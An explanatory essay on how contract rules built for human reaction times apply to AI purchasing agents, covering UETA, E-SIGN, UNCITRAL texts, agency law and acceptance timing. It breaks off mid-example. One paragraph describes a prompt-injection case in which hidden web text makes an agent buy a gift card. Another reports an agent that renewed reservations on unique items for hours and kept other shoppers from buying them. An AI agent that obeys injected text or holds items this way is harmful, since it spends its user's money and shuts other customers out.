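# Contract rules built on human reaction time and the AI agents that strain them

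## How contract rules assume a human pace

Contract law determines when a promise is binding, what it covers and how someone can get out of it. Most of its rules are older than the computer. Judges and legislators developed them for merchants who wrote letters and shoppers who stood at a counter, and their time limits suit such people. For example, buyers get a "reasonable time" to complain about faulty goods and two weeks to reconsider a distance purchase.

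AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out steps towards a goal with little or no human input, now make purchases too. Some can act faster than any person could follow. Far more act while nobody is watching, and this is the bigger difficulty for many contract rules.

### How a contract comes about

A contract usually starts with an offer, a proposal definite enough that the other side only has to say yes. Saying yes is called acceptance, and it binds both sides. In English and German law, a price on a shop's website normally just invites offers. The customer makes the offer by placing an order, and the shop accepts by confirming the order or sending the goods.

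English law generally lets people revoke, or withdraw, an offer at any time before the other side accepts it. German law instead holds people to their offers for as long as a reply could reasonably take, unless they ruled this out when they made the offer.

The terms of a contract cover price, quantity, delivery dates, renewal, liability and where to sue. In consumer sales the seller writes nearly all of them. Courts look for assent, which is outward conduct, such as a signature or a click, that the law treats as agreement, even if the buyer never read or understood the terms. The next stage is performance, when one side delivers and the other pays. Goods may then turn up broken, or someone may notice that a price was missing a digit, and a further set of rules governs complaints and refunds.

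### What an AI agent adds

At each of these stages, an AI agent can stand in for its user, the person or firm on whose behalf it acts. Vending machines already sell without a shopkeeper, and stock-control programs have long reordered goods when supplies run low, but a person sets in advance what these machines trade and at what price. An AI agent chooses the product, the seller and when to buy. In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, Stern and Greenwood call systems that can commit a user's money without human review "transactional agents". They attribute this ability to access to outside services such as payment processors, a memory of the user's preferences, and the capacity to adjust after earlier results.

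In law, an agent is a person or firm with authority to bind someone else. Software is neither, so an "AI agent" is not an agent in the legal sense. Stern and Greenwood point out that a program cannot enter an agreement of its own or be held responsible for one in court. Its user is the party to the contracts it makes, and statutes have recognised contracts made by automated means since the 1990s.

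Two invented agents illustrate the problems. A household agent has 300 euros to spend on things its user's home needs. It compares shops, orders and pays without asking the user again, perhaps a few times a week. A wholesale agent buys stock for a distributor. It places ten orders a second with suppliers whose systems answer automatically, and nobody at the distributor sees an order before it goes out.

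### Four human limits

A letter of acceptance used to spend days in the post, during which the person who had made the offer did not know whether a contract existed. The rules on when an acceptance or a revocation takes effect divide the risk from this delay between the parties. Under the common-law mailbox rule, an acceptance takes effect when it is sent, while under a receipt rule, a message takes effect when it reaches the addressee or the addressee's system. Messages between the wholesale agent and its suppliers arrive in a fraction of a second, which leaves much less risk to divide, although two messages can still cross.

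The rules on assent to standard terms start from the fact that people have little attention to spare for reading them. Courts in the United States ask whether the circumstances would have led a reasonable person to look for the terms, a standard called inquiry notice. Legislators elsewhere make sellers display certain facts prominently before the buyer pays. Software can easily read forty pages of terms, but the user, who is bound by the contract, has then read none of them. Busch (2025), in *Consumer Law for AI Agents*, traces this difficulty to consumer law's general premise that humans make the buying decisions.

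People also need time to reflect, so some purchases come with a cooling-off period, a fixed time in which the buyer may withdraw without giving a reason. EU law gives consumers 14 days for most online purchases. The period protects shoppers who buy on impulse or under pressure, and those who buy goods online that they have never held. The household agent might not buy on impulse, but it has not held the goods either, and its user may dislike what arrives.

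Rules on notices and mistakes also depend on how long someone needs to spot a fault and step in. A business that receives defective goods must usually tell the seller within a reasonable time or lose its remedy. A party that has made a serious error can sometimes undo the contract for unilateral mistake, if the other side knew of the error or, in some legal systems, should have known. In either case, a person has to look at the goods or the price and see that something is wrong.

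This sorting is rough because some rules involve more than one limit. A cooling-off period also gives a buyer the chance to spot an unfavorable term, and a notice takes time to arrive, like any other message. Still, each family of rules depends mainly on one limit, and AI agents do not change all four limits in the same way.

### Two ways a rule can fail

A right under contract law can expire before a person has time to use it. Suppose the wholesale agent offers to buy 500 boxes of printer paper and the supplier's system accepts a tenth of a second later. English law lets the distributor revoke the offer until it is accepted, but a person needs roughly a quarter of a second just to press a button when a light comes on, so no employee could revoke in time. A program could, if someone had written it to look for reasons to revoke.

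In other cases the rule operates on its old timetable, and losses pile up while a human-length period runs. Say a fault makes the wholesale agent overpay by two euros on every order, and a manager spots this after 20 minutes. For someone checking invoices, 20 minutes is quick. The agent has by then placed 12,000 orders and lost 24,000 euros. The arithmetic is simple:

loss = orders per second × seconds until someone steps in × loss per order

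A rule that gives people a reasonable time to react doesn't limit how many orders can be placed in that time. It worked well enough when people placed the orders, because they placed very few per second.

The household agent mostly avoids this problem because it stops once it has spent 300 euros, whether or not anyone has noticed a fault. Its budget is a small example of advance consent, in which a user sets limits and permissions before an AI agent acts instead of approving each transaction. The agent can still commit the user to more than 300 euros, because a subscription at 30 euros a month fits within the limit on the day of purchase but costs 360 euros over a year.

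Not every human-length period causes trouble. If the household agent buys one coffee machine and the user finds it on the doorstep, the user gets the full 14 days because they run from delivery. The rule works as its drafters intended, even though a machine decided to buy.

### What agents can buy now

Consumer products are close to the household agent, with one important difference. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026 for subscribers paying 100 dollars a month. On 2 December it opened them to its 20-dollar plan and, for the first time, to users in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). A Dot can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts its user connects. Each has its own computer in the cloud, so it keeps working after the user closes the app (Keverenge,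 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). It can also act after a sale. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a television its user bought weeks ago now costs 300 dollars less, checks the store's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request.

OpenAI controls payment more tightly. Dots pay through ChatGPT Wallet, which is currently available only to subscribers in the United States. The user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and approves the purchase with a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). Meta's rival agent, Muse, launched in the UK on 24 November. A user can ask it to look for a gift, then close the app while it continues comparing options (GeekRadar,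 2026, *Meta launches Muse in the UK*). Like Dots, Muse needs the user's approval at checkout, even if the user has already connected the store and saved a payment method.

The household agent does not ask again, so it goes a step further than both. OpenAI intends to take that step. Steele reports that it expects users to delegate more over time. Consumer distrust may hold it back. Sataua (2026), in *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out*, found that most consumers did not trust AI enough to let it spend their money, and Sandle (2026), in *Consumers want AI to help them shop*, reports similar findings from new European research. However, Busch (2026), in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, cites estimates that AI agents could handle between 10 and 20 per cent of e-commerce transactions in 2030, though the market is so young that these estimates are little better than guesses.

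The approval step matters for contract law because it brings a person back into the purchase. Busch argues that lighter protection may be enough in such cases, since the consumer has a last chance to catch bad terms or a bad choice by the agent. That seems a little optimistic. GeekRadar notes that the correct price for the wrong shoe size is a plausible total, and a tired user will approve it. A renewal clause deep in the seller's terms is even harder to catch from a list of items and a total.

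### Web pages and programming interfaces

Agents reach sellers in two ways. Some browse the same web pages as people, loading a page, finding the button and clicking it. Others use a programming interface, which lets one program send structured data directly to another. Busch names two shared standards for these exchanges, the Universal Commerce Protocol and the Agentic Commerce Protocol.

At some of Meta's retail partners, a customer can connect an account so that Muse can retrieve a booking or reorder something, while at others Muse navigates the retailer's website. OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in the autumn of 2025 and quickly moved away from it, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). With ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI wants agents to pay in a way that businesses can accept with their existing systems. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026),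 it asks websites to make sure they do not block agents by accident. However, Steele mentions retailers and service providers that ban AI agents from their platforms.

The difference matters legally because a browsing agent still reaches a page with a button and a link to the terms when it agrees, even if no person sees them, while an agent that calls an interface does not. Consumer law presupposes screens, so Busch wanted the Digital Fairness Act to address agents. The European Commission proposed the act later, in November 2026.

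The route an agent uses to place orders also affects its pace. A browsing agent has to wait for pages to load and for its model to work out each step. OpenAI tests its models on LifeVal, a set of 169 everyday tasks that includes shopping. Park (2026), in *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크*, shows from the chart data that OpenAI plots the estimated delay per attempt in minutes. Cost also limits the pace. At the highest reasoning setting, one attempt by GPT-6 Astra costs an estimated 20 dollars. Browsing is therefore too slow and expensive for placing ten orders a second. The wholesale agent must use interfaces, and it probably leaves individual orders to much simpler code while the AI model sets the plan.

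Most consumer agents still work in seconds or minutes, roughly as long as a person takes. They also make many errors. The most advanced models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta failed more than a third of the time on ShellBench, a benchmark that draws on more than ten million anonymised real interactions, according to *OpenAI向全球ChatGPT Plus用户推送智能体Dots，支持自动盯降价与授权付款*, published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). If an agent takes four minutes to buy the wrong thing, a person watching it has ample time to step in.

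A test by The Verge shows that a time limit can fail even when an agent doesn't act quickly. The RealReal, a website for second-hand luxury goods, lets shoppers reserve an item for 20 minutes. Radar Digital's *Meta AI agent reserves luxury products for hours* reports that Muse kept renewing its reservations on ten items for hours without buying any, which prevented other customers from buying one-of-a-kind pieces. Renewing ten reservations every 20 minutes takes 30 renewals an hour, which a person could keep up for an afternoon, though hardly anyone would bother.

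## Contracts that no person reviewed

When the wholesale agent trades with a supplier's system, no person on either side reads the orders. Lawyers once doubted that these orders could form a contract. In the textbook account, two parties make a contract by agreeing, and it is hard to see what two firms have agreed on if neither knows about the order.

US courts dealt with an early version of the problem without any statute. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), an insurer's computer had reinstated a driver's lapsed policy after the driver had an accident, and the insurer wanted to disown the reinstatement. A federal appeals court held the insurer to it, reasoning that a computer does what its programmers tell it to do, so the company had to answer for the result. That description fits AI agents much less well than it fit the computers of 1972, but the legislation that followed rests on nearly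 the same idea.

### The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act

Contract law in the United States is mainly state law. To keep these laws similar, a national body of lawyers, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, drafts model statutes that each legislature can enact. One of these is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA. Forty-nine states have adopted it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, and the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* gives New York as the exception.

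UETA lets electronic records satisfy the many older laws that required paper and ink, and it leaves the rest of contract law unchanged. It applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, though a court can infer that agreement from how they behaved.

Section 2 defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic records "without review or action by an individual". It defines an automated transaction as one in which, on at least one side, no individual would ordinarily review what happens. The official comments describe a customer who orders from an online bookshop whose computer confirms the sale, and a carmaker whose computer orders parts from a supplier's computer. Both are automated transactions. A purchase by one of OpenAI's Dots, which needs its user's approval at checkout, is also an automated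 transaction if the shop's computer accepts the order. The household agent's purchase is automated on both sides.

Section 9 covers attribution, which means deciding whose act a system's action is. An electronic record is attributable to a person if it was "the act of the person", and any kind of evidence can prove this, including a password or another security procedure. According to the comments, a person's acts include those of the person's electronic agent. For example, a purchase order is the buyer's whether the buyer types their name at the foot of it, an authorised employee types the buyer's name, or a computer programmed to reorder stock adds it. The Commissioners conceded that this might look obvious, but they wanted to make sure that nobody would attribute an order to the machine itself.

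Under Section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract by interacting, "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" the agents' actions or the resulting terms. A person can also form a contract with an electronic agent, for example by clicking a button that they know will complete the deal and are free not to click. Ordinary contract law determines the terms. The wholesale agent's order can therefore create a contract, but Section 14 doesn't settle whether the supplier's forty pages of conditions are part of it.

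The drafters still had to find an intention to contract, and in the comment to section 14 they located it in "the programing and use of the machine". On this view, the distributor formed its intention when it set up the wholesale agent, and every later order relies on that intention.

### E-SIGN and the 2005 convention

Under section 101(h) of the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act of 2000 (E-SIGN), 15 U.S.C. 7001(h), a contract can't be denied legal effect solely because electronic agents took part in making it, as long as their actions are "legally attributable to the person to be bound". E-SIGN has no rule for deciding when an action is attributable, so state law governs that question. The relevant law is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) in most states and largely case law in New York.

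E-SIGN's definition of an electronic agent is nearly the same as UETA's, but it depends on whether an individual reviewed the action at the time. A manager who reviews the week's orders on Friday therefore does not change the legal nature of an order sent on Monday.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafts treaties and model laws on trade. Its Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts (2005) covers contracts between parties in different countries, but not purchases for personal or household use. Article 12 applies when an automated system contracts with a person or another automated system. A court may not refuse to enforce the contract solely because no person reviewed each of the system's actions or the contract itself.

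Most of these texts use the phrase "sole ground", so the lack of human review can't invalidate a contract by itself, but every other objection can still be raised. If the supplier lied about the quality of the paper, the distributor can contest the contract just as it could if two salespeople had agreed to it in a meeting.

### The 2024 Model Law

UNCITRAL returned to the subject because of AI. In 2018 the Czech government proposed that the commission's secretariat monitor legal developments around AI and smart contracts, which are programs that can carry out a contract automatically. A working group took up automated contracting in 2022. It started with principles, which it tested at an online event with the European Law Institute. The institute has since drafted its own model rules. The commission adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting by consensus in July 2024. A model law is a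 template, so it binds nobody until a state enacts it.

In its guide to the text, UNCITRAL (2025) explains that an "automated system" may be deterministic (always giving the same output for the same input) or non-deterministic. The definition therefore covers AI agents without mentioning AI. The drafters also avoided the words "autonomous" and "decision" because either might suggest that software has a will of its own.

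Article 5 keeps the convention's rule and extends it to single actions by a system, such as making an offer or rejecting an insurance claim. An optional paragraph protects contracts that a system performs, whether or not the system made them. Under article 6, a contract can be valid even if its terms exist only as computer code or depend on data that keep changing. The wholesale agent could agree to buy paper at whatever price a market feed shows on the day of delivery, as long as the contract meets the usual requirements of certainty.

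Article 7 matters most for AI agents. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing actions, perhaps in the rules of a trading platform, that procedure applies. Otherwise an action belongs to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". An unexpected outcome alone does not prevent attribution. If the household agent sets out to buy dishwasher tablets and unexpectedly orders 40 boxes, the order is still the user's. Other rules, including the law of mistake and the Model Law's optional article 8 on unexpected actions, determine whether the user can get out of it.

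The person who "uses" a system is not always easy to identify. Older UN texts were written for parties that programmed or ran their own systems, whereas most people who have an AI agent rent it from a company. Under UNCITRAL's guide, the user is the person with the strongest link to the action, judged objectively. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its operating limits and who benefited. In the household agent's case, the user deployed it and receives the goods, while the company behind the model controls most of how it works. The user probably has the stronger link, and few people would want OpenAI to be treated as the buyer of a customer's dishwasher tablets. The user can still bring any claim they have against the company for a badly designed product.

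Under Article 10, a party cannot escape the consequences of its actions on the sole ground that an automated system carried them out. This applies, for example, to a seller that breaks a consumer law or a distributor that fails to pay. The working group first considered requiring operators to ensure that their systems comply with the law. It dropped that approach as its focus shifted from operators, which may be outside companies, to the contracting parties.

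The drafters also dropped a rule on state of mind. Courts often need to know what a party intended or knew, and one suggestion was to infer this from the system's design and the circumstances in which someone put it into operation. UNCITRAL left the matter to judges because legal systems differ so much on these requirements. This leaves an awkward gap in a text written with AI in mind, since the older UETA's comment answers the question in a single sentence.

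### Why the law binds the user

Under these rules, the order is the user's even if the user did not want that particular purchase and set up the agent with great care.

Contract law generally judges people by their outward conduct, which supports enforcing contracts that no person reviewed. In *Hotchkiss v. National City Bank* (1911), the American judge Learned Hand wrote that a party's words would normally bind it even if 20 bishops testified that it had privately meant something else. A supplier that receives an order for 500 boxes of paper cannot see whether a manager, a spreadsheet or an AI model produced it. If the order looks serious, the supplier should be able to rely on it and ship the paper.

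The distributor is also better placed to control the risk, because it chose the agent, set its limits and can switch it off. If it could disown any order that no person had approved, it could keep the paper when prices rose and back out when they fell. Suppliers would then ask for a human signature, leaving little point in automating the orders.

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, reach a similar position by a different argument in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). Many legal rules depend on what someone intended. AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, so a firm might escape liability by handing the work to software. Ayres and Balkin would therefore hold the people behind an AI program to objective standards, so that replacing a human with an AI agent would not lower anyone's duty of care. They mainly discuss areas such as defamation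 and copyright, but the argument extends fairly easily to contracts because courts already look at the parties' conduct more than their private intentions.

### Programs that nobody can predict

UETA's drafters had predictable programs in mind, and assumed in their comments that an electronic agent can act only within "the technical strictures of its preset programming". But in the same comment they raised the possibility that computers might learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions within the useful life of the act, and invited courts to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly. An AI agent therefore fits the definition easily, but it is less certain that the reasons behind the rule still hold.

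A firm that told its computer in 1999 to order 200 tyres whenever stock fell below 50 had in effect chosen each order in advance. The household agent's user typed a sentence about things the home needs and set a budget. They did not program the model, cannot inspect it and could not have guessed which kettle it would pick. UETA's comment gives two sources of intention, programming and use, and only use is present here. Kern similarly argues in *From Code to Consent* that UNCITRAL's older texts do not adequately address AI's autonomy.

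A version of this objection came up early in the drafting of UETA. One proposal would have given users two defences, one for malfunctions and one for unpredictable operation. The final act contains neither. It has special rules for some errors in section 10 and leaves most others to the general law of mistake. A malfunction defence sounds workable, although a supplier can rarely tell a malfunction from an odd but genuine order. A defence of unpredictable operation would be unworkable for AI agents, because a non-deterministic system can be unpredictable even when it works perfectly, and the defence would cover nearly everything it did.

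The objection is stronger against the AI company than against the supplier, which relied on an order that looked real and had no influence over the agent. The user often has less control over the agent than the company that built the model. Yet the Future of Privacy Forum describes providers that use contract terms to make users responsible for purchases, and notes that courts might find the broadest of these terms unconscionable (too unfair to enforce). Strict attribution is a sensible way to decide who the buyer is, but a poor way to decide who should finally pay for a bad purchase.

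Hijacked agents are a harder case. In a prompt injection, someone hides text on a web page, and an AI agent that reads the text obeys it as if it came from the user. Suppose this makes the household agent buy a 250-euro gift card. UETA's comments allow for a buyer who claims that a hacker intervened, but here the user's own agent placed the order with the user's payment details. Under article 7 of the Model Law, the order is probably still attributed to the user, because UNCITRAL's guide deals with interference by third parties under article 8. If the seller planted the text, the user could rely on the law of fraud. If a stranger planted it and the seller had no reason to suspect this, the user may be bound by the purchase.

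### A tool or a legal agent

UETA and the Model Law both treat software as a tool. Deborah DeMott, sole reporter for the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US agency law, defends this view in a forthcoming article. Mik (2026) reviews the article with some relief in *A Warning on Agentic AI*. DeMott argues that agentic AI is an instrumentality that a developer creates and a user deploys, that it is not the legal agent of either, and that its ability to work independently makes no legal difference.

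Other lawyers would borrow from agency law, which has long had rules for people who exceed their instructions when acting for someone else. A legal agent can bind the principal through actual authority, which comes from what the principal told the agent, or through apparent authority, which comes from what the principal led the outsider to believe.

Suppose a fault lets the household agent exceed its 300-euro limit and buy a coffee machine for 450 euros. If the law treats the agent as a tool, the purchase binds the user. Under agency law, the agent had no actual authority to make the purchase. But the shop did not know about the limit, and the user had connected the agent to a shop account and a payment card, so a court might well find apparent authority, which would also bind the user.

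The results differ more when the shop knows about the limit. The Future of Privacy Forum mentions protocols through which merchants can learn what a user has authorised. A shop that received a limit of 300 euros and still sold the machine for 450 could hardly rely on apparent authority. A court that regards the agent as a tool would need another way to release the user from the contract, most likely the law of mistake.

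Under agency law, a principal can also ratify an unauthorised act by approving it afterwards. The law then treats the act as authorised from the start. Approval can be express or shown by conduct, such as keeping and using the coffee machine. The principal must know the important facts and accept the whole deal or none of it. If the agent is merely a tool, the user has nothing to ratify, because the user was a party all along.

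Ratification would suit a household quite well, since it lets the user choose whether to keep a purchase that broke the instructions. It would be a nuisance for the wholesale agent, because at ten orders a second a manager would face 36,000 orders an hour and cannot knowingly approve orders without looking at them. Until the manager ratified them, suppliers wouldn't know which unauthorised orders they could count on. The distributor could also wait to see where prices went before deciding. Agency law limits such speculation, because the supplier may withdraw before ratification, and ratification comes too late if circumstances have changed so much that it would be unfair to the supplier. Even so, the contract has to wait for a person to approve it, which the electronic-transactions statutes were meant to avoid.

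Agency law also does not formally fit AI agents, because both sides must consent to an agency relationship and software cannot consent. A human who falsely claims to have authority must usually compensate the outsider. An AI agent has no money of its own, so if the user refuses to ratify the contract, the shop has nobody to sue, except perhaps the developer.

Some proposals would fill that gap or work around it. PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a plan for a new type of corporate entity for AI agents. A bill from Senator Mark Warner, described in CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026), would instead have AI agents act like fiduciaries, who must put their clients' interests first. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Riedl, 2025) uses agency law to identify what can go wrong and software engineering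 to remedy it. A payment server that rejects any charge above 300 euros would have stopped the coffee machine under either theory.

The tool view is the better starting point for fast trading because it identifies the buyer as soon as the order goes out. Agency law is still needed when an employee of the distributor runs the wholesale agent. Article 7 may attribute the agent's orders to the employee, and agency law then attributes them to the distributor. UNCITRAL's guide allows for this.

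### Enactment and revision

The Model Law is more than two years old, but enactments are hard to find. By 2024, more than 90 states had taken up UNCITRAL's 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce. The 2005 convention was in force in 18 states, and more than 30 had put its main provisions into their own law. A UNCITRAL status table (2025) lists Singapore and Russia as parties to the convention, but not the United States or the United Kingdom.

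The Model Law may spread through other texts. According to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, the Commonwealth Secretariat published a model statute in 2025 to help its members adopt the newer UN texts, including the one on automated contracting. In a May 2026 note, UNCITRAL (2026) outlined a merger of six of its e-commerce texts into one. The draft keeps the attribution rule and raises the possibility of applying it outside contracts.

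UETA, by contrast, shows little sign of revision. The body that drafted it, now called the Uniform Law Commission, authorised seven new committees in early 2026. None of them covers electronic contracting, according to the commission's *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026). The commission's *Study Committees* does list a group on artificial intelligence, but that group studies how state governments use the technology.

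## When an acceptance or a revocation takes effect

Even if an order is clearly the distributor's, the parties can disagree about when it became binding. The timing matters most when one side changes its mind while a message is on its way.

### The mailbox rule

In September 1817, wool dealers wrote to a manufacturer in Bromsgrove, offering fleeces and asking for an answer by post. SCL's *E-mail and the Postal Rule* recounts that they sent the letter to Leicestershire instead of Worcestershire, so the offer, dated 2 September, arrived on the 5th. The manufacturer posted an acceptance the same day. It reached the dealers on the 9th, a day after they had given up waiting and sold the wool to someone else.

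In *Adams v Lindsell* (1818), the Court of King's Bench held that the contract was formed when the manufacturer posted its acceptance of the dealers' offer. The judges reasoned that if the dealers were not bound until the reply reached them, the manufacturer should not be bound until it heard that the reply had arrived, and so on without end.

Two programs face the same regress, which computer scientists call the two generals problem. Over a line that may lose messages, no number of confirmations can make both sides certain that they agree. *The signficance of Adams v Lindsell* (2020) argues that the paradox is a problem for contract theory whether or not one looks for a "meeting of the minds". But the paradox doesn't favour posting over receipt, because treating acceptance as effective at either event ends the chain of confirmations.

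The better argument for the rule is that someone who had posted an acceptance could start arranging transport or a resale at once, without waiting days to learn whether a revocation had arrived first. Rawls (2009), in *Contract Formation in an Internet Age*, traces the rule's arrival in the United States to an 1830 New York case. American courts later extended it to the telegraph.

This certainty puts the risk of a lost letter on the offeror, the person who made the offer. In *Household Fire Insurance v Grant* (1879), Grant applied for shares, and the company posted a letter of allotment that never arrived. When the company failed, its liquidator demanded the unpaid price, and the Court of Appeal held that Grant had to pay even though he had not known the shares were his. An offeror can avoid this result by requiring actual notice of acceptance. In *Holwell Securities v Hughes* (1974), an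 option to buy a house required "notice in writing", so a letter lost in the post did not exercise it.

A revocation, by contrast, takes effect only when it reaches the person who received the offer. In *Byrne v Van Tienhoven* (1880), a Cardiff firm posted an offer to sell tinplate to buyers in New York on 1 October and posted a revocation on the 8th. The buyers received the offer on the 11th and accepted by telegram the same day, well before the revocation reached them, and the court found a contract. If a revocation took effect on posting, nobody could safely act on an offer, since a letter withdrawing it might already be on its way.

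By telegraph, a revocation and an acceptance could cross within minutes. In *Stevenson v McLean* (1880), the seller of some iron telegraphed at 1.25 p.m. that he had sold it to someone else. The buyers telegraphed their acceptance at 1.34, before his message reached them, and they also won.

### Telex and the receipt rule

Telex printed in one office whatever a clerk typed in another. In *Entores Ltd v Miles Far East Corporation* (1955), a London company had made an offer by telex and a company in Amsterdam had accepted it. An English court could take the case only if the contract was made in England or English law governed it. The Court of Appeal held that an acceptance by telex takes effect when and where it is received, so the contract was made in London.

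Lord Justice Denning reasoned from simpler cases to telex. If an aircraft drowns out a shouted acceptance, the speaker has to shout again. If a telephone line goes dead, the caller has to ring back. If the ink fails on a telex machine, the receiving clerk will notice and reply "not receiving". In each case someone can notice the failure and fix it immediately. Denning added that an offeror who fails to ask for a missed message to be repeated is bound if the sender reasonably believes it arrived. If the offeror missed the message through no fault of their own, there is no contract.

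The House of Lords confirmed the receipt rule in *Brinkibon v Stahag Stahl* (1983), but Lord Wilberforce warned that "no universal rule" could cover messages sent at night or through other people's machines. He said courts should look to the parties' intentions, business practice and a judgment about where the risk should lie.

Kasiraja (1984), in *Contract by Telex*, thought the exception mattered more than the rule because most telex machines by then ran unattended. Without a clerk at the other end, nobody could reply "not receiving", and Kasiraja would have applied the postal rule. Many machines returned an automatic "answer-back" code, but some did so even when a broken ribbon had left the page blank.

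The wholesale agent is in much the same position as Denning's clerk, because when it sends an acceptance to a supplier's interface, it usually gets an automatic reply within a fraction of a second. But the reply may come from a server at the edge of the supplier's network when the program that records orders has crashed. The agent then has the equivalent of an answer-back code for an acceptance the supplier never recorded.

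### The UN sales convention

The United Nations Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods (1980), or CISG, governs many sales between businesses in different countries. Unlike either English rule, it separates the moment the offeror loses the power to revoke from the moment the acceptance takes effect. Under article 18 (reproduced in UNCITRAL's digest of the case law), an acceptance takes effect when it reaches the offeror. Under article 16, however, the offeror can revoke only if the revocation reaches the other party before that party has dispatched its acceptance. Sending the acceptance therefore prevents a later revocation, but if the message gets lost there is no contract. Article 22 also lets the accepting party withdraw its acceptance if the withdrawal arrives no later than the acceptance.

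Article 24 defines "reaches" as delivery to the addressee personally or to their place of business or mailing address. The CISG Advisory Council (2003), a private group of scholars that publishes opinions on the convention, applied the word to electronic messages. In its view, an offer or revocation reaches the addressee when it enters the addressee's server, and an acceptance is dispatched when it leaves the sender's server. The addressee must have agreed, explicitly or implicitly, to receive messages of that kind at that address.

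### When a message counts as sent or received

Section 15 of UETA defines when an electronic record is sent and when it is received. The Maine Legislature's enacted version, *Time and place of sending and receipt*, provides that a correctly addressed record is sent when it enters a system outside the sender's control. It is received when it enters a system that the recipient uses for records of that type and can retrieve it from. Both definitions require a form that the recipient's system can process, so an order in a data format the system can't process is neither sent nor received. The parties can agree on other definitions.

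A record counts as received "even if no individual is aware of its receipt". UETA's comments compare this with a letter that the addressee never opens. The rule also covers messages that no software has read yet. If the wholesale agent checks for new messages ten times a second, a revocation can be legally received almost 100 milliseconds before the agent reads it.

Similarly, under Article 10 of the UN's 2005 convention on electronic communications, a message is dispatched when it leaves a system under the sender's control, and received when the addressee can retrieve it at an address they have designated. According to the explanatory note in UNCITRAL's *United Nations Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts* (2007), a message is presumed retrievable once it reaches that address, but the addressee can rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that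 a security filter made retrieval impossible. Rawls would put that risk on the recipient, who chooses the filter. The issue already matters for AI agents, because some retailers block them.

If the sender uses an address that the addressee did not designate, the addressee must also become aware of the message. Awareness has no obvious meaning for a firm where only software reads the inbox. UNCITRAL accepts as evidence of awareness an automatic record that the addressee's computer retrieved or displayed the message, so retrieval by an AI agent might be enough.

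UETA leaves it to state contract law whether an acceptance takes effect on sending or on receipt. UNCITRAL also left this open, deliberately avoiding a rule that might conflict with national law. Its newer Model Law on Automated Contracting sets no time of dispatch or receipt.

The definitions can still make the choice between dispatch and receipt irrelevant. Article 10 treats the two as simultaneous if both parties trade on the same marketplace and the message never leaves its system. Under UETA, they are also simultaneous if the buyer's server sends the message directly to the seller's, because the first system outside the buyer's control is then the seller's own.

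### The dispute over e-mail

E-mail revived the old argument, since it is nearly as fast as telex but may sit unread for days. O'Shea and Skeahan (1997) urged lawyers to settle the question so that businesses could use e-mail with some certainty. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* applies the rules for face-to-face dealings to "substantially instantaneous two-way communication", but American writers did not settle the question and disagreed even on whether e-mail was two-way.

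According to Rawls, E. Allan Farnsworth excluded e-mail from the mailbox rule without much explanation, Valerie Watnick wanted to keep the rule, and Paul Fasciano regarded e-mail as the rule's last bastion. Ian Macneil argued in 1964 that no single rule could deal with every lost or delayed acceptance. A model statute for software and information contracts adopted the receipt rule, but only Maryland and Virginia enacted the statute, mostly because of objections to its other provisions.

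Rawls would apply the receipt rule to everything, including letters. With e-mail, she argues, the accepting party is exposed to a late revocation for a few seconds or minutes instead of days, and can easily ask for confirmation. The recipient controls the server, or at least chooses the company that runs it, and so should bear the risk that the server fails.

The best counterargument was that the time of sending is easy to prove but the time of receipt is not. A federal appeals court took this view in *In re Marin Motor Oil* (1984), where a telex was sent at 11.04 to a machine that was switched off until the next morning. Rawls answers that receipt now means arrival at the system, and that machines record it. In one case she cites, a fax activity report and telephone company records showed that a fax had arrived before a deadline. Her answer works for deadlines measured in hours but is less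 convincing for two messages that cross in milliseconds.

### Two messages within 40 milliseconds

Suppose a supplier has offered the distributor 500 boxes of paper. The supplier's system then revokes the offer just as the wholesale agent accepts it. Each message takes 30 milliseconds to arrive. Measured from ten o'clock exactly on an accurate clock, the events are:

- 0 ms: the supplier sends the revocation
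- 10 ms: the agent sends the acceptance
- 30 ms: the revocation reaches the distributor's server
- 40 ms: the acceptance reaches the supplier's server

| Rule | Revocation | Acceptance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox rule | effective on arrival, 30 ms | effective on sending, 10 ms | contract at 10 ms |
| Receipt rule for both messages | effective on arrival, 30 ms | too late, 40 ms | no contract |
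| CISG | too late, since the acceptance left at 10 ms | effective on arrival, 40 ms | contract at 40 ms |

German domestic law would also produce a contract at 40 milliseconds, unless the supplier had reserved the right to revoke.

Suppose the distributor's clock is accurate and the supplier's runs 50 milliseconds behind. The distributor's log shows the acceptance leaving 10 milliseconds after ten o'clock and the revocation arriving 30 milliseconds after. The supplier's log shows the revocation leaving 50 milliseconds before ten o'clock and the acceptance arriving 10 milliseconds before.

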